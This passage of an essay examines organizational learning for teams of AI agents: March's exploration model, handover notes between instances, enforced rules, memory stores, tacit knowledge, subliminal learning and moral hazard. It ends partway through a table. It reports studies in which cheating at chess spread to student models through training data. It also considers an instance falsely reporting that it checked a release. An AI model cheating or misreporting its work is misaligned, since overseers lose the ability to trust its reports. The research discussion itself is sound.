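This formula assumes that the organization never forgets. *Organizational learning curves* (Argote, 1996) discusses whether that is true, and whether the gains reside in individual workers, in the organization's structure or in its technology. Researchers can account for forgetting by letting part of the accumulated knowledge fade each month. If a firm keeps 90% of its knowledge each month and produces nothing for a year, it has about 28% (0.9¹²) left.

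In 1990, Argote and Dennis Epple listed staff turnover, which seems a likely cause of forgetting, among the reasons why some organizations learn faster than others. With Sara Beckman, however, they found no significant effect of hiring and departures in the yards that built Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War. *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007) used the original records and estimated that the yards' rate of forgetting was far lower than earlier estimates, and possibly zero.

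This is encouraging for agent teams because it suggests that an organization can keep its know-how even as its workforce changes. However, the yards never replaced everyone at once, so the workers who stayed could teach the new ones.

### March's model

Some turnover may even help an organization learn. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, showed this with a simulation of 50 people in a world of 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. Everyone starts with random beliefs, including no opinion on some facts. The organization has a code, a shared set of beliefs like those in its rules and procedures, which starts with no opinion on anything. Two things happen in each round:

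- **Members learn from the code.** Where a member disagrees with the code, the member adopts its belief with a fixed probability.
- **The code learns from members.** It moves toward the majority view of those members who are right about more facts than it is.

Nobody in the model observes the world directly. The code can improve only by adopting correct beliefs from members whose beliefs differ from it, and members who learn quickly from the code soon lose those differences. The organization therefore ended up with the most knowledge when the code learned fast and the members learned slowly.

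Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, derives a formula that makes the reason clear. Suppose the code is wrong about a fact and only one member is right. In each round, the code learns the truth from that member with probability q, and the member adopts the code's error with probability p. If the member gives in before the code has learned, the truth is gone for good. A round leaves things as they were with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the chance that the code learns in time is q divided by 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), or

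q / (p + q − pq)

| How fast members adopt the code's beliefs | Slow code (q = 0.1) | Medium code (q = 0.5) | Fast code (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (p = 0.1) | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| Fairly fast (p = 0.5) | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| At once (p = 1) | 10% | 50% | 90% |

March then had some members leave in each round and replaced them with newcomers who had random beliefs. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. But if members learned quickly from the code, moderate turnover improved it, because a few newcomers had correct beliefs about things the code got wrong.

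Turnover mattered most when the world changed. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping per round, an organization without turnover learned at first, but its knowledge later fell to the level of guessing because everyone had come to agree with an outdated code. Replacing about 10% of the members per round prevented this. The best turnover rate depends on how fast the world changes. For an organization with one member and medium learning speeds, Jo's formula gives a best rate of about 14% per round if the fact has a 2% chance of changing to a random value, and about 26% if it has a 10% chance.

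### When every newcomer is the same

March's model gives two reasons to expect little variety in an agent team, even though turnover adds variety in the model and an agent team has more turnover than any firm. Both reasons are inferences from the model, since none of the studies in this section tests them directly.

First, fresh instances resemble each other. A newcomer in March's model has a one in three chance of being right about a given fact, so there is a 98% chance that at least one of ten newcomers is right. If all ten held the same beliefs, the chance would still be one in three. Instances of one model aren't quite that uniform, because sampling varies their answers, but they share many of their errors.

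The other reason is that they all read the same memory file before they start work. March warned that turnover would produce much less exploration, the search for new possibilities, if recruits arrived with beliefs closer to the code. The bottom row of the table shows an instance that reads the whole file and believes it. If that instance's first guess was right and the file is wrong, the team has only one chance to notice.

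March's model has an important omission, though, because its members never observe the world, whereas an instance runs tests and reads error messages. Ten identical newcomers on ten different jobs will see different parts of the world, so their jobs can supply the variety they lack. This helps only if they trust what they see over what they read in the file.

An operator can also mix fast and slow learners, a remedy that is difficult to use in a firm. March found that such a mixture did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement but the fast ones got most of the benefit, so no individual had a reason to learn slowly. An operator doesn't have to persuade anyone and can start one instance in five without the memory file. To learn from the results, the operator needs a verifier that shows when that instance did better. March's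 simulation could identify the better-informed members because it contained the right answers.

### What a short note leaves out

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, 2026) measures how much knowledge survives when one instance hands over to the next. (A different Liu wrote *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*.) The experiment used 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent is shown two dials, two buttons and four lamps. It has to work out that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, that one button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, and that taking too long brings everything to a stop.

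An agent gets one life of 13 to 60 moves and a score from 0 to 5. The layout changes between lives but the rules do not, so only knowledge of the rules is worth passing on. The rules fit in 300 characters. A fairly weak model reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without help and 95.8% with a note of that length from the designer.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain left the next a 300-character note based on its own life and the note it had received. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent scored about as well as the single agent had after four lives. For the other two, it scored about as well as the single agent had after 2.5 and 3 lives. The chain's gains from experience were between 19% and 48% smaller than the single agent's.

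Two more versions of the chain showed where the loss came from. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| Who plays the next life | What that agent starts with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent | Everything it has seen and said | 4.24 |
| A new agent | The full record of all earlier lives | 4.29 |
| A new agent | A short note written from the full record | 3.47 |
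| A new agent | A short note written from the last note and one life | 1.65 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score as long as the full record was passed on. Cutting the record to a 300-character note once lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each new note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82. Rewriting the note from the full record each time therefore recovered 70% of the loss. It recovered 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was worse at summarizing a long record.

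Liu picked each model's worst worlds for this comparison, so chance probably makes the losses there look somewhat larger than they are. Across all 56 worlds, rewriting from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61%.

The notes show that a chain learns slowly because it passes on conclusions well but is poor at reaching new ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, when one note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time. But the next note added a missing rule only 14% of the time and corrected a false one only 16% of the time.

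Suppose the web shop's double charges happen only when a customer uses a voucher and pays just before midnight. Three instances each handle one complaint and note the order number and the refund. None mentions the time of day, because it doesn't look important in a single case. A fourth instance could find the pattern from the three full records, but not from the notes.

Asking for better notes hardly helped. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 on its worst worlds when told to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when told to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Increasing the note limit from 300 to 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for observations the model could not yet explain.

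People did better in the 2021 study by Tessler and colleagues on which Liu modeled the experiment. Participants formed chains of eight, and each person had two lives in a new video game before writing advice for the next. By Liu's account, those chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. This doesn't show that people write better notes, because Liu's agents faced a new layout every time and could not pass on a route that had worked. Many of the worlds also took more than one life to understand. A fair comparison would have people play Liu's worlds.

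The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses in real work would be as large. The experiment also recorded every screen and action, which is easy for an instance but impossible for an employee, because some of what an employee knows is hard to write down. Still, the experiment gives operators a simple rule of keeping the full record and writing each new summary from it. Many systems instead add to a running summary as the context fills up, and that arrangement did worst of the four tested.

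### Rules that apply to whoever has the job

A note has an effect only if a successor reads it and acts on it. In a firm, colleagues who know a routine correct a newcomer who skips a step. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which software does the correcting. Agents that keep running into the same problem propose a rule. Once the rule is validated and approved, the system turns it into a check that applies to whoever holds the job.

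In one run, agents kept changing the interfaces between parts of the program, which broke other agents' work. At step 12 of 336, an agent proposed a rule that nobody could approve such a change without comparing it with the written specification and running current tests. The team adopted the rule at step 21 and amended it twice. The system enforced it 211 times.

Du and colleagues ran 360 trials covering ten software projects, three models and four types of team, with each combination repeated three times. They measured the share of requirements that a team met completely. Teams that could make rules met 19.8%, while otherwise identical teams that could not met 14.1%. The gain was smaller over a simpler team with neither the rules nor the other machinery, which met 16.0% but used about six times as many tokens as the teams with rules.

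In the most relevant test, agents received rules they had not helped write. New teams with no memory worked on a new product. The test used one model, with 30 runs per condition.

| What the new team inherited | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.4% |
| The rules as text | 34.6% |
| The same rules, also enforced by software | 41.2% |

Rules can outlast the agents who wrote them, much as a routine outlasts a firm's staff. More than half of the gain came from agents just reading the rules. The extra benefit of enforcement is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points. All the tests involved software, where a program can easily block a step, so enforcement might be harder in work such as negotiating with suppliers.

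Enforcement also makes a bad rule more harmful. Du and colleagues let agents revise and retire rules, but an agent that joined after the original problem may not know why a rule exists, so it may not know when the rule has become useless.

### How memory shaped four simulated firms

The kind of lesson a team stores may matter as much as how well the team stores it. *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) simulated four firms through nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In each period, departments played by models proposed strategies, a critic attacked them, and a chief executive decided what the firm should become. A judge then scored the decision and added lessons to a Playbook, which the departments had to cite or argue against in later periods.

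Three firms whose Playbooks dealt mostly with technology, markets and buyers changed their identity at all eight transitions between periods. The fourth firm had 15 lessons, all about how to test an idea before investing in it. It changed identity only three times and ran small trials for fifty simulated years without building a product. In March's terms, it kept refining an existing method and explored very little.

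But four firms are too few to show that memory caused the difference. The fourth was also the only one whose critic had a lasting context of its own, and this critic required numerical targets before any investment. Either the critic or the Playbook could have made the firm cautious, and the critic's requirement may well have shaped the Playbook. The firms were probably not independent either, since the later ones probably had access to the first one's records.

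The scores don't show which memory was better. The same model played each firm and its judge, and it already knew how the technology of 1990 to 2020 had turned out. Scores rose over time, but the judge also saw more signs of hindsight in the later periods, so the rise may not reflect learning. The cautious firm received the highest average score for the historical periods, partly because the scoring rewarded avoiding hindsight and didn't measure whether the firm had built anything. A designer would have to give the same firm different Playbooks and leave everything else unchanged to learn what a Playbook does.

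### Logs, notes and weights

An agent team can keep a lesson in logs, in notes and skill files, or in the model's weights. Logs record what happened. Notes and skill files contain what someone concluded from it, and a skill file describes how to do one kind of job, sometimes with code. A developer can change the weights by further training.

| Store | How fast a lesson gets in | Which instances it reaches | Typical failure |
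|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Immediately and automatically | Those that someone gives the log to, which have to read it | The evidence is there, but nobody finds it or connects it |
| Notes and skill files | Minutes, once someone has drawn a conclusion | Every instance that reads the file | A false or outdated rule that all of them follow |
| Retrained weights | Usually days to months, including tests | Every instance of the new version, whatever it reads | A false lesson that is hard to find and remove, or the loss of an older skill |

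Logs contain the evidence that notes leave out, but they are long, and reading them takes up context and costs money. It's also unclear whether an instance does better with the raw record or with lessons drawn from it. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. With the model Kimi K3, giving an agent its complete history worked at least as well as the methods that summarized it. With Claude Opus 5, two of the summarizing methods scored higher on average than the complete history, but only by 0.6 and 3.1 points out of 100.

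One of those runs shows how a conclusion can do harm. In a game about making gems, a combination of ingredients failed, and the system added a rule to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. The original record would have shown that nobody had tried it, but an agent with only the rule had no reason to check.

A rule that was true when written can also become false. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, point out that outdated knowledge often fails without warning because it still looks relevant to the question. They also cite research in which agents got worse when their memory grew without limit, as errors in old entries spread to new ones. Ding and colleagues describe an old summary that overrides fresh evidence because the search for relevant memories ranks it higher. They also describe an agent that learns a skill from one success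 and repeats it where it no longer fits.

The shipyard studies examined how fast organizations forget, and a team with a memory file may have the opposite problem. A clerk who last dealt with the payment company two years ago will probably be unsure of the details and check them, but a note from two years ago reads just as it did when it was new. If someone wrote that the company never sends a confirmation twice, and the company has since changed its system, every new instance starts out confident of the same mistake. A date and a link to the original log would at least give an instance a reason to check.

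Retraining has the widest reach because it changes what every new instance starts with, before it reads anything. It suits lessons that hold across many customers and jobs, but not the web shop's refund limit, which may change next month. A shop that rents its model often can't retrain it. If a false lesson enters the weights, the developer can't delete it like a line of text and may have to train again or go back to an earlier version.

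Lessons also get copied from one store to another, so an operator who finds an error has to trace where it was copied. Suppose an instance misreads a log and writes a note that all the shop's prices are in euros. Another instance copies this into a skill file for refunds, and the developer later uses records of those refunds as training data. The operator can still find the right currency in the log, but has to correct the note and the skill file separately, and neither correction changes the trained weights.

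## Whether know-how still resists transfer when all workers share weights

Logs, notes and training can preserve a lesson only if someone has recorded it, and firms leave much of what they know unrecorded. Suppose the web shop has no written procedure for releasing new versions of its software. Every Thursday an engineer named Maria puts the latest version on the servers and watches the graphs for half an hour. Sometimes she reverses a release before any alarm goes off. When colleagues ask how she knew, she can only say that the graphs looked wrong.

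The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such know-how tacit knowledge and observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. Hadfield and Koh count this difficulty among the limits on the size of human firms and attribute it to how slowly people communicate. But speed is only part of the problem, since Maria could talk for a week and still not fully explain what she sees in the graphs.

Information can also be hard to transfer when it is fully written down. In 1994 the economist Eric von Hippel called information "sticky" if it costs a lot to transfer to where someone needs it. The forty files behind the double charge are sticky in this sense, because a new worker has to read and connect them before using them.

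Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander built a theory of the firm on this problem. Their 1992 article, *Knowledge of the firm, combinative capabilities, and the replication of technology*, argues that firms are better than markets at sharing and transferring knowledge. Some of that knowledge lies in how people cooperate. For example, when Maria phones the warehouse before a release, the manager knows to stop printing shipping labels without being told, and neither could run the release alone.

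To repeat the procedure in a second office, the shop would have to turn it into instructions and training. Kogut and Zander's later study, *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, found that how fully a capability is codified and how easily people can teach it significantly affect how fast it transfers. It also describes a dilemma, since competitors can probably imitate more easily whatever a firm can easily communicate internally. *Knowledge and Organization* notes that researchers usually discuss "sticky" knowledge inside firms separately from knowledge that "leaks" out of them.

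Shared weights probably sharpen this dilemma. If the shop puts Maria's procedure into a skill file, every instance it runs can use the file immediately. A rival that rents the same model and gets the file can also have its instances use it immediately, whereas the rival's human engineers might need time to learn the background. The shop's best protection may be that parts of the procedure, such as the call to the warehouse, make sense only at that shop.

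### What slows transfer inside a firm

Good practices often fail to spread even between offices of the same company. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) reports that performance gaps of two to one between otherwise comparable units are fairly frequent, and that some reach ten to one. The study used 271 observations of 122 attempts to transfer a best practice within eight companies. Szulanski counted a transfer as difficult if it caused many problems that the people involved could not handle routinely, at any stage from deciding on the transfer to using the practice every day.

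Szulanski then compared these difficulties with nine possible barriers. The main ones were the recipient's lack of absorptive capacity (the ability to take in and use new knowledge), causal ambiguity (uncertainty about why a practice works), and an arduous relationship between source and recipient. People had usually blamed motivation instead, such as a source reluctant to share or a recipient who distrusts ideas from outside. The study measured associations, so it doesn't prove that removing a barrier would speed up a transfer, but it is still useful to ask whether copying a model would remove each of the three main barriers.

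Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognize the value of new knowledge, take it in and apply it. It depends largely on what the recipient already knows, so an engineer who has never run a database can do little with an expert's advice about one. Copies of a model share the same training, which removes most of this barrier. Their contexts still differ, so an instance that hasn't read the relevant files may not understand a note from one that has. The barrier also returns if the operator moves part of the team to another model. If an explanation is beyond the model, no copy has the additional training needed to interpret it for the others.

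Causal ambiguity means that nobody can say exactly why a practice works. Maria releases software on Thursdays, from her own laptop, with a script she wrote years ago, and any of these might be why her releases work. A fork avoids this problem by copying everything in its parent's context, relevant or not. This works while the setting stays the same, but if the shop opens a branch with different servers, someone again has to know which details matter. An operator can investigate this more easily than a firm can, by running twenty copies on a test system, each with a different item removed from its context.

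The last barrier, an arduous relationship, matters because passing on tacit knowledge may take many conversations, which go better between people who communicate easily and know each other well. Copies have no history of conflict, and a fork needs no conversation. But a fresh instance that finds a note unclear can't ask its author about it once the author's context has ended, unless the operator still has the transcript and resumes it.

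### Where the release procedure is stored

Suppose the shop now gives Maria's job to model instances. Some of the know-how, such as how to write a release script or read an error log, is already in the weights. Every copy has it before the first release, so nobody has to transfer it.

Other know-how comes from a single instance's context. For example, an instance handling a software release may find that the payment service rejects gift vouchers until someone restarts it. A fork made afterward has this in its context too, but a fresh instance has it only if someone writes it down or provides the log.

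Maria's call to the warehouse is in neither place. No file or log mentions it, so a thousand copies have no more information about it than one does. Their general skill can hide the gap, because an instance asked for a release procedure will write a sensible standard one that looks complete. Every copy would then release the software while the warehouse was still printing labels. To prevent this, someone has to watch Maria work, ask about the exceptions and record the answers. A human trainee at the next desk might have learned about the call without anyone thinking to mention it.

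### What a new agent can inherit as text

*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent can use another's written experience. The system reviews each finished case and sorts the lessons into four modules: facts about the field, rules drawn from past failures, a library of skills that worked, and an order for presenting old cases, from easy to hard. A new agent received the modules but not the original transcripts.

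The new agent scored a perfect 4.0 on all six kinds of task, which included diagnosing a failed training run and planning a long series of operations across several systems. On two of the tasks, the researchers then removed one module at a time:

| What the new agent inherited | Average score |
|---|---|
| All four modules | 4.0 |
| All except the skill library | 3.4 |
| All except the rules from failures | 3.3 |
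| All except the ordering of cases | 3.2 |
| All except the facts about the field | 3.0 |
| General rules only, not drawn from cases | 2.9 |

Skill files appear to help, though in this test they mattered least of the four. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the modules came from the same six projects as the test tasks and the agents wrote analyses and plans instead of carrying them out. Ma and colleagues also attribute some of the gains to better coverage of the points the evaluator was looking for. A file that lists those points would raise the score whether or not it conveyed deeper judgment. Du and colleagues' software teams are better evidence that written lessons transfer, because they inherited rules for a new product and then had to build something that passed tests.

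Models also have skills that written instructions fail to convey. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, asked a model to count how often a letter occurred in a list of words and reply with just the number. Training on 39,600 examples raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. The best instructions the researchers tried raised it only to 29.8%, and adding worked examples to the instructions made the model worse.

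This resembles Polanyi's tacit knowledge because the trained model could do something that the written instructions couldn't teach an untrained one. Unlike Maria's skill, though, the model's skill is stored in weights that anyone with access can copy exactly. A skill file could also make up for this gap by including a short program that counts letters, but that works only for skills that someone knows how to program.

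### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training can also transmit things that nobody put into words. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on the numbers, it came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. The preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

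In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, training on the teacher's output adjusts the student's weights to make that output more likely. If both models started with the same weights, those adjustments also tend to make the student more like the teacher in other ways, including which animals it prefers.

Skills can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues had a teacher model that was good at counting letters answer unrelated questions, removed any text about letters or spelling, and trained a student model on the rest. In the most successful version, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, gained nothing from such answers, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on counting.

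A harder skill barely passed through text. The teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network, and its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's output. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's unrelated text explained none of it. When the student instead learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words, its predictions explained 38%.

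Later results conflict on whether transfer requires a shared base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same numbers, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favorite in 57% to 80% of answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

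*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has the most systematic comparison, using small models that differ in known ways. A student counted as a success if it gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful students | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
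|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was more common than chance would explain in every row, so it doesn't require identical weights, though they make it far stronger. Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model were good teachers but poor students, or the reverse. An operator who moves know-how between different models therefore has to consider both the source and the recipient, as Szulanski did with offices.

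The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied training with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of additions to them. In one test, a student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when its prompt opened with the same standard sentences as in training, and in 12.9% without them. The effect disappeared in their experiments when training adjusted all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when adjusting all the weights of a much smaller model, so the results may differ because of the models and settings used.

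Even when subliminal learning transfers a trait, the student may not acquire exactly what the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference for something similar to the teacher's favorite instead. This makes subliminal learning a poor way to transfer know-how deliberately.

This kind of transfer matters more as a way for bad habits to spread. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher model cheat at chess, then trained student models on the probabilities behind its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Habits do not spread this way when one instance reads another's messages, because reading does not change the weights. But a developer who trains the next version on the shop's release records might pass on a habit of skipping tests,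 even after deleting every record that mentions it.

### Copying one worker and merging many

*What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that tacit knowledge will copy perfectly. This holds in a strong sense for a single model instance, since a fork can do whatever its parent could, including things that neither could explain. The fork won't always make the same choices, because of sampling, and forking doesn't copy the people its parent worked with, such as a warehouse manager. Copying whole teams, as Patel suggests, would preserve the way their members cooperate if every member is an instance.

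Patel expects that when millions of copies are merged, every bit of their tacit knowledge will be "perfectly preserved, shared, and given due consideration". This is harder to support, because each copy has learned something different and there is no single state to duplicate.

Explicit summaries, the simplest of Patel's routes, leave out whatever their writers can't express. There would also be too many for the central model to read. If a million copies each wrote 500 tokens a day, it would receive 500 million tokens daily, enough to fill a million-token context 500 times. Other instances would have to summarize the summaries, and chains of short notes lose a lot of information. Sharing internal representations, as in Hogwild! Inference, has worked for a few instances on one task, but the result lasts only as long as their shared context.

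The remaining option is to change the weights. Training on the copies' records could transfer more than the records state, as experiments on subliminal learning show, but the student models in those experiments usually acquired only part of what their teachers had. Merging what several copies have learned is also difficult because their lessons may conflict. For example, one copy might learn to restart the payment service before a release in Germany, while another learns to restart it after a release in France. The merged model would have to learn both rules and when each applies.

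One of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments tested whether a conditional rule can pass through unrelated data. Their teachers answered in French 95.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the probabilities behind the teachers' number sequences did so only 23.5% of the time, and never answered in French without such a name. They had learned when the rule applied but followed it unreliably. This is weak evidence against merging, because training on records that show the rule in use would probably work much better. It does suggest that the unstated part of a lesson may transfer only weakly.

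Patel partly concedes the point in a footnote, suggesting that AI firms may want to keep communicating in discrete tokens because the bottleneck forces models to compress information into insight. That may well be good advice, but compression discards detail, so it is hard to combine with perfect preservation.

Researchers could test the claim about merging directly by having a hundred copies each learn a different company's release procedure on the job, then training one successor on all their records. At each company, they would compare the successor with the copy that had worked there.

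## Whether incentive theory applies to workers without pay or careers

A firm benefits from know-how only if the people who have it choose to use it. After each release of the web shop's software, Maria could watch the graphs for half an hour or for only five minutes. Most releases go well either way, so her employer would rarely notice the difference. Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent, a usage much older than "AI agent". Moral hazard is the problem that arises when the principal cannot observe the agent's effort.

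### What Holmström assumed about workers

Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Oliver Hart, wrote three of the main papers on this problem. The earliest, from 1979, is about pay that depends on results. Suppose the web shop gives a salesperson a share of voucher sales. A good Christmas raises that person's income and a recession cuts it, however hard they work. Most people dislike this uncertainty, so the shop has to pay more on average to compensate. *Bengt Holmstrom and the Black Box of the Firm*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, explains Holmström's finding that a contract should use any information that makes it clearer what the worker did, because this lowers the extra pay. The shop could, for example, reward only the difference between its sales and its rivals'. The result depends on the worker wanting money and disliking both effort and risk.

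In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström studied workers who share what they produce. Suppose two people each decide whether to check their own work. A check costs the person $40 worth of effort and adds $60 to the team's income, which they split equally.

- If both check, the team earns $120 and each is left with $60 − $40 = $20.
- If one stops checking, the team earns $60 and the shirker keeps $30 without any effort.

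So each does better by shirking, although both would be better off if both checked. Holmström's remedy was an outsider who pays each worker $60 if the team earns the full $120, and otherwise keeps the money. A worker who expects the other to check then loses the $60 by shirking. Two partners with no outsider cannot credibly make this threat, because they would have to throw away whatever they had earned. Holmström concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships.

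In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the paper, Border (2004) states the assumptions that each worker cares only about their own effort and pay, and can see the team's total output but not the other workers' effort. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that the remedy does not generally work for people who dislike risk.

The last paper, *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), explains why people may work hard without a bonus. Employers learn how able someone is by watching their performance, and future wages depend on what they conclude. Workers therefore work to influence that judgment. This can help or harm the current employer, depending on how well the worker's interests match the employer's. A surgeon might spend the hospital's money on work that mainly impresses other hospitals. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected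 some mathematical errors but left the results qualitatively the same. The results require a worker whose ability is still uncertain and who cares about a later career.

A model instance earns nothing, bears no financial risk and has no next employer. But its actions can still be hidden, which is the other half of moral hazard. An instance can report that it checked a release when it only glanced at the graphs, and the shop may not be able to tell. Holmström's remedies change what a worker stands to gain or lose, so they can't work on an instance unless something substitutes for pay.

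### Agreement among copies and agreement with the owner

*What fully automated firms will look like* argues that a company run by copies of its chief executive would have no principal-agent problem of the usual kind, in which employees pursue something other than the company's profit. This assumes that copies that agree with each other also agree with the people they work for, but they may not.

A common aim removes the conflict among Holmström's team members, but it helps the owner only if the owner has the same aim. Suppose every instance in the web shop's complaints department tries to close as many complaints as possible. None of them shirks at the others' expense, since they are all trying to raise the same total, but together they could ruin the shop by refunding everyone who writes in.

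Patel acknowledges part of this in a footnote. He expects a worse principal-agent problem between the AI workers, who would know everything about the company, and the outside shareholders, who would know about as little as they do now. The shareholders would then have to judge workers who agree with one another.

### Paying to help a partner

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmström's team problem into a text game for language models. Two agents each choose an option in their own case. One option in each case is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, that agent must incur a cost k and give up the reward for answering an easy question of its own. It can then post an anonymous warning. The team succeeds only if both agents choose the best safe option.

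In the main test, a script played the partner. If the model paid for the fact, the team always succeeded, and if it didn't, the team always failed. The team reward was worth 1.0 in total, and the model received a share α of it. Its payoffs were:

- For answering its own question: 0.35, plus 0.15 for a correct final choice, or 0.50.
- For paying to learn the fact: 0.15 for a correct final choice, plus α, minus k.

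Paying is better for the model itself if 0.15 + α − k > 0.50, which gives

α > 0.35 + k

At k = 0.10, the threshold is therefore a share of 0.45. With a share of 0.40, the model gets 0.45 if it makes the sacrifice and 0.50 if it doesn't, so a selfish player would keep its own reward. The team would lose a reward of 1.0 to spare that player a sacrifice of 0.45.

Each model made 3,015 decisions at different costs and shares. The share at which three of them began to pay stayed close to the prediction, with an average error of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often they paid when paying would leave them slightly worse off, equally well off or slightly better off.

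| Model | Worse off by 0.05 | No difference | Better off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

But across all decisions where paying was against their private interest, Opus 4.8 still paid 46.3% of the time and Fable 5 paid 97.9% of the time. Both models correctly identified the more profitable choice every time Malenfant tested them, so neither had misunderstood. In their written explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner away from the unsafe option. Opus 4.8 paid in only 14.8% of cases when the loss was 0.05, so it must have paid more often when the loss was larger, which no theory of self-interest predicts.

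An employer might welcome workers who behave this way, but the behavior did not carry over when models played the whole game without scripted partners. Fable 5 paid the price of the fact in 55.6% of cases when that price was zero, in 5.6% when it was 0.15, and in none when it was 0.40. Its teams never succeeded, whatever the price.

GPT-5.6 Sol changed in the other direction. In the unscripted game, with equal shares, two agents who both pay get 0.65 − k each, where k is the cost of paying, and two who both refuse get 0.35. An agent that refuses while its partner pays gets 0.50. So each agent gains by refusing once k exceeds 0.15, although the pair does better by paying until k reaches 0.30. This is the same problem as in Holmström's team. Yet Sol kept paying until around the point where it no longer benefited the pair. It paid in 98.9% of cases when k was 0.15, 70.0% when k was 0.30, and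 4.4% when k was 0.40.

These payoffs exist only in the prompt, so no instance gained anything from a high score or lost anything by paying. A model that follows the formula is doing what the text describes as its job, so Sol's results show that it can play Holmström's worker accurately when a prompt describes the role. They are much weaker evidence that an instance will shirk or make sacrifices in a job whose instructions contain no payoffs.

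### Promises of money and other rewards

Some users promise a model a tip or threaten it with a penalty, hoping for better work. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested promised pay on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Offering money for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy.

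Some of these tasks left little room for a promise of pay to have an effect. The models already got every addition right without one. They solved only 25% of the sudokus, but a promise of pay could hardly have increased their effort much, because Belotti and colleagues had already set the reasoning effort to "high" where a model allowed it and cut every answer off at 2,048 tokens.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) also compared a model's ratings of its own motivation with its performance. When promised money, the small model Mistral 7B rated its motivation before the task at 85.0, compared with 81.0 without the promise, but its average performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01. When the prompt mentioned losing money instead, the rating rose to 89.2, but performance did not change significantly. An employer relying on the ratings alone would have wrongly concluded that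 both prompts worked.

Models may not care about money, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered them outcomes they had already chosen. Seven models first made many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The researchers used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the models' other choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition. The researchers told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. A panel of other models compared the texts without knowing what the writers had been offered.

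| Change to the prompt | How often the panel preferred the resulting text |
|---|---|
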